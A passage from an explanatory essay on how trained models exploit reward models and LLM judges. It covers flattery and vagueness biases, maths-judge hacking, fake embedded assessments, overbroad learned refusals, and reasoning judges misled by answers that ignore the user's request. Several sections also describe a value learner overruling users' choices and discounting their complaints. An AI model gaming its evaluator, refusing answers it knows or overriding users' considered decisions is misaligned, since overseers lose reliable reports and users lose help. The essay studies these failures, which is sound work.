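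The reward models favored flattery about as much as people did, but the evaluators chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time. Vagueness is the most troubling of the five features for a value learner, because a vague account of a loan leaves the borrower knowing little but contains little that anyone could call false.

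This seems to happen partly because models exaggerate patterns in human choices. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Those choices may have been sensible, since careful answers are often well organized. But a reward model can learn to favour the list itself, and a system trained on its scores can then produce answers that contain lists but aren't careful.

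Other biases come from pretraining rather than from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used ten leading reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than those built on Google's Gemma models, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

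Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and that many didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

Ranking single words is very different from judging someone's life choices, and the training experiments used small models. But if someone turns down a promotion to stay near their parents, a reward model that leans towards achievement may score this as a mistake, while one that leans towards relationships may score it as a considered choice. People would also disagree about this case, but a system trained on one reward model's scores is always scored according to that model's leaning, so it has an incentive to push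 users in the same direction.

### Judges under sustained pressure

In maths, researchers can hide the right answers from both the judge and the model being trained, then use them later to check whether the answers the judge approved were correct. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, using a fixed judge's approval as the reward. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters and solved 33% of the test problems before this training. The number after each judge's name is its size in billions of parameters.

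| Judge | Answers accepted before training | Accepted after 150 steps | Answers correct after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |

Every judge came to accept more answers, but none made the model detectably better at maths. With the smallest judge, the model ended up getting almost every answer wrong, and the judge approved nearly all of them. Training the same model on the true answers left its accuracy at 32%, so the judges caused the steep falls in accuracy but not the lack of improvement. For the larger model, training on the true answers produced a real gain of about 5 percentage points.

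The wrong answers could look ordinary. The 7B Qwen judge accepted one in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. A false certificate of informed consent might look ordinary too, with a single wrong number in an otherwise sound document.

The same thing happens with much more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind on harder maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model soon became better at the problems than its judge, and after that its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks presented as someone else's assessment of the work. The judge's written evaluations shrank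 from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### When an error covers a whole category

Individual wrong verdicts may do less lasting damage than systematic ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. When the judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model mostly memorized that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

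A judge's rejections had a much wider effect when they covered a whole category. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. One judge with a strict threshold rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that weren't in the training set. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten them.

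The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was above 98%. The model generalized from a dozen rejections, refusing to give even most of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took the judge's verdicts at a more lenient threshold and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The refusal rate was 5% when they accepted all 12 and 90% when they rejected them all. Ordinary measures of accuracy and of how often the model abstained didn't reveal the lost answers.

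No one has run the equivalent experiment with "mistake", but suppose a judge is slightly too likely to label religious fasting a mistake, and a developer uses a strict threshold. A value learner trained on the judge's verdicts might overrule nearly everyone who fasts, including people whose fasts the judge would have accepted. The learner might still explain correctly why people fast. Categories on which people disagree seem especially vulnerable, because a judge is likely to be less confident about them, as the Qwen judge was about Rome.

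### Stronger judges

Wang's results partly support using a better judge as a remedy. Within each family, the model exploited the larger judge less deeply. But size isn't the only factor, since the 7B Qwen judge resisted exploitation much better than the 7B OLMo one. A judge also has to be far more accurate than most tests can show. To keep the chance of an error below 1% in an independent search of a million plans, ε would have to be about 1 in 100 million, which is a thousand times smaller than in the earlier example and too small to verify with a few thousand test cases.

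High agreement on a test set may not carry over even to ordinary new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned on a small set until its labels exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set, they matched only 51.9% of the time.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true standard. Smaller judges learned from its ratings, and other models were then trained against those judges. Models trained against judges that didn't reason got higher and higher scores from them, while the large model's ratings fell. With reasoning judges, the large model's ratings rose too, so the training appeared to succeed.

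When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the trained models had learned to write answers that didn't do what the user asked but led the judges to rate this as appropriate. These answers misled the large model too. One of the trained models, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a popular creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1. Before this training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges had differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model. Improving the judge had therefore produced failures that were harder to notice, because the evaluator had the same weakness.

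Combining judges has a similar limit. When Yue and Vance replaced their single judge with a majority vote of five, the two models they trained still gave up 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals, because the judges shared the doubt. Language models learn from much the same text, so a panel of them may well share a doubt about fasting too.

Another way to strengthen a judge is to give it a critic's arguments. In the debate method Kenton and colleagues tested, one copy of the model solves the problem and another criticizes the solution before the judge decides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. More usefully, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak instead of falling. A critic could likewise argue that the saver's refusal was reasonable, or point to what the lender omitted.

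But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited the number of words. They think critics would usually win this way without such limits. They also warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder for a judge to recognize when a question has no objective answer. Questions about whether someone made a mistake often have no objective answer.

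### Searching less and updating the definition

Limiting the search helps because a system that considers 100 plans instead of a million will rarely encounter a one-in-100,000 error. But it will also miss many good plans, and the protection weakens as more people use the system. If 1,000 people each ask for a decision every day, the system considers 100,000 plans a day, and the daily chance that at least one search encounters an error is again 63%.

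In training, developers can limit the search by penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point. Yue and Vance used such a penalty, and the model stopped using the category anyway. Developers can also stop training before the model's accuracy starts to fall, but Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can tell when to stop without true answers. Lyu and colleagues found that the time before a model exploited a flaw was roughly inversely proportional to how often the flaw earned rewards at the start. If that holds more widely, halving how often a flaw earns rewards at the start doubles the time before the model exploits it, so a run twice as long would still reach the problem.

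Updating the definition is more promising, since it lets the judge learn from the errors that a system has found. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes one method that trains the reward model on the system's current behavior, so that the training data include new tricks as they appear. The survey still considers keeping judges reliable under sustained optimization an open problem.

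Corrections can also overshoot or leave another flaw to exploit. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples that marked the exaggerated answers as worse, and overall conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Conflict over vagueness fell a great deal, but conflict over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already rewarded flattery slightly less than people did and retraining widened the gap. Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw by rule in four runs, and in three of them the model went on to exploit the flaw they had predicted would come next.

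Updating a learned definition of "mistake" is also difficult because the system can dismiss the best evidence against it, which often comes from the people the definition misjudges. If the savings assistant treats its user's complaint as another symptom of bias, the complaint won't count as a correction. The system is therefore most likely to filter out evidence of the errors that most need correcting. Developers can avoid this by sending every complaint to someone outside the system, however the model has labeled it.

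### Human review

A person who checks the winning plans will catch some errors. Suppose the reviewer catches nine in ten wrong top scores, so that one plan in a million has a wrong top score that the reviewer would miss. A search of a million independently drawn plans still has a 63% chance of finding such a plan, down from near certainty without the reviewer. This assumes that the system isn't also searching for plans that reviewers approve.

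If the reviewers' verdicts go back into training, the system will be optimized to win their approval. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make a language model more convincing without making it more correct, so that people approved wrong answers more often. Leon Lang and colleagues have since proposed modelling what evaluators believe about a system's behaviour, so that a value learner can discount approval based on false beliefs. This is a sensible way to interpret feedback, but the model of people's beliefs is itself a learned definition that the system can exploit.

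Reviewers do better when they can check something other than the account the system has prepared. A reviewer who has all 20 facts can see what the lender left out, which someone who reads only the disclosure will probably miss, as the borrower did. The reviewer might also ask the borrower, without prompting her, what she will pay in the second year. A system can try to evade this check too, but the easiest way to pass it may be to tell her the rate.

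It's harder to find such a check for "mistake". A reviewer can compare the borrower's answer with the contract, but has nothing similar to check when the saver knows the returns and the risks and still prefers to leave her money where it is. Any procedure that classifies her refusal as a bias depends on a judgement she might reasonably reject, and a system that benefits from overruling her has an incentive to find such a procedure.
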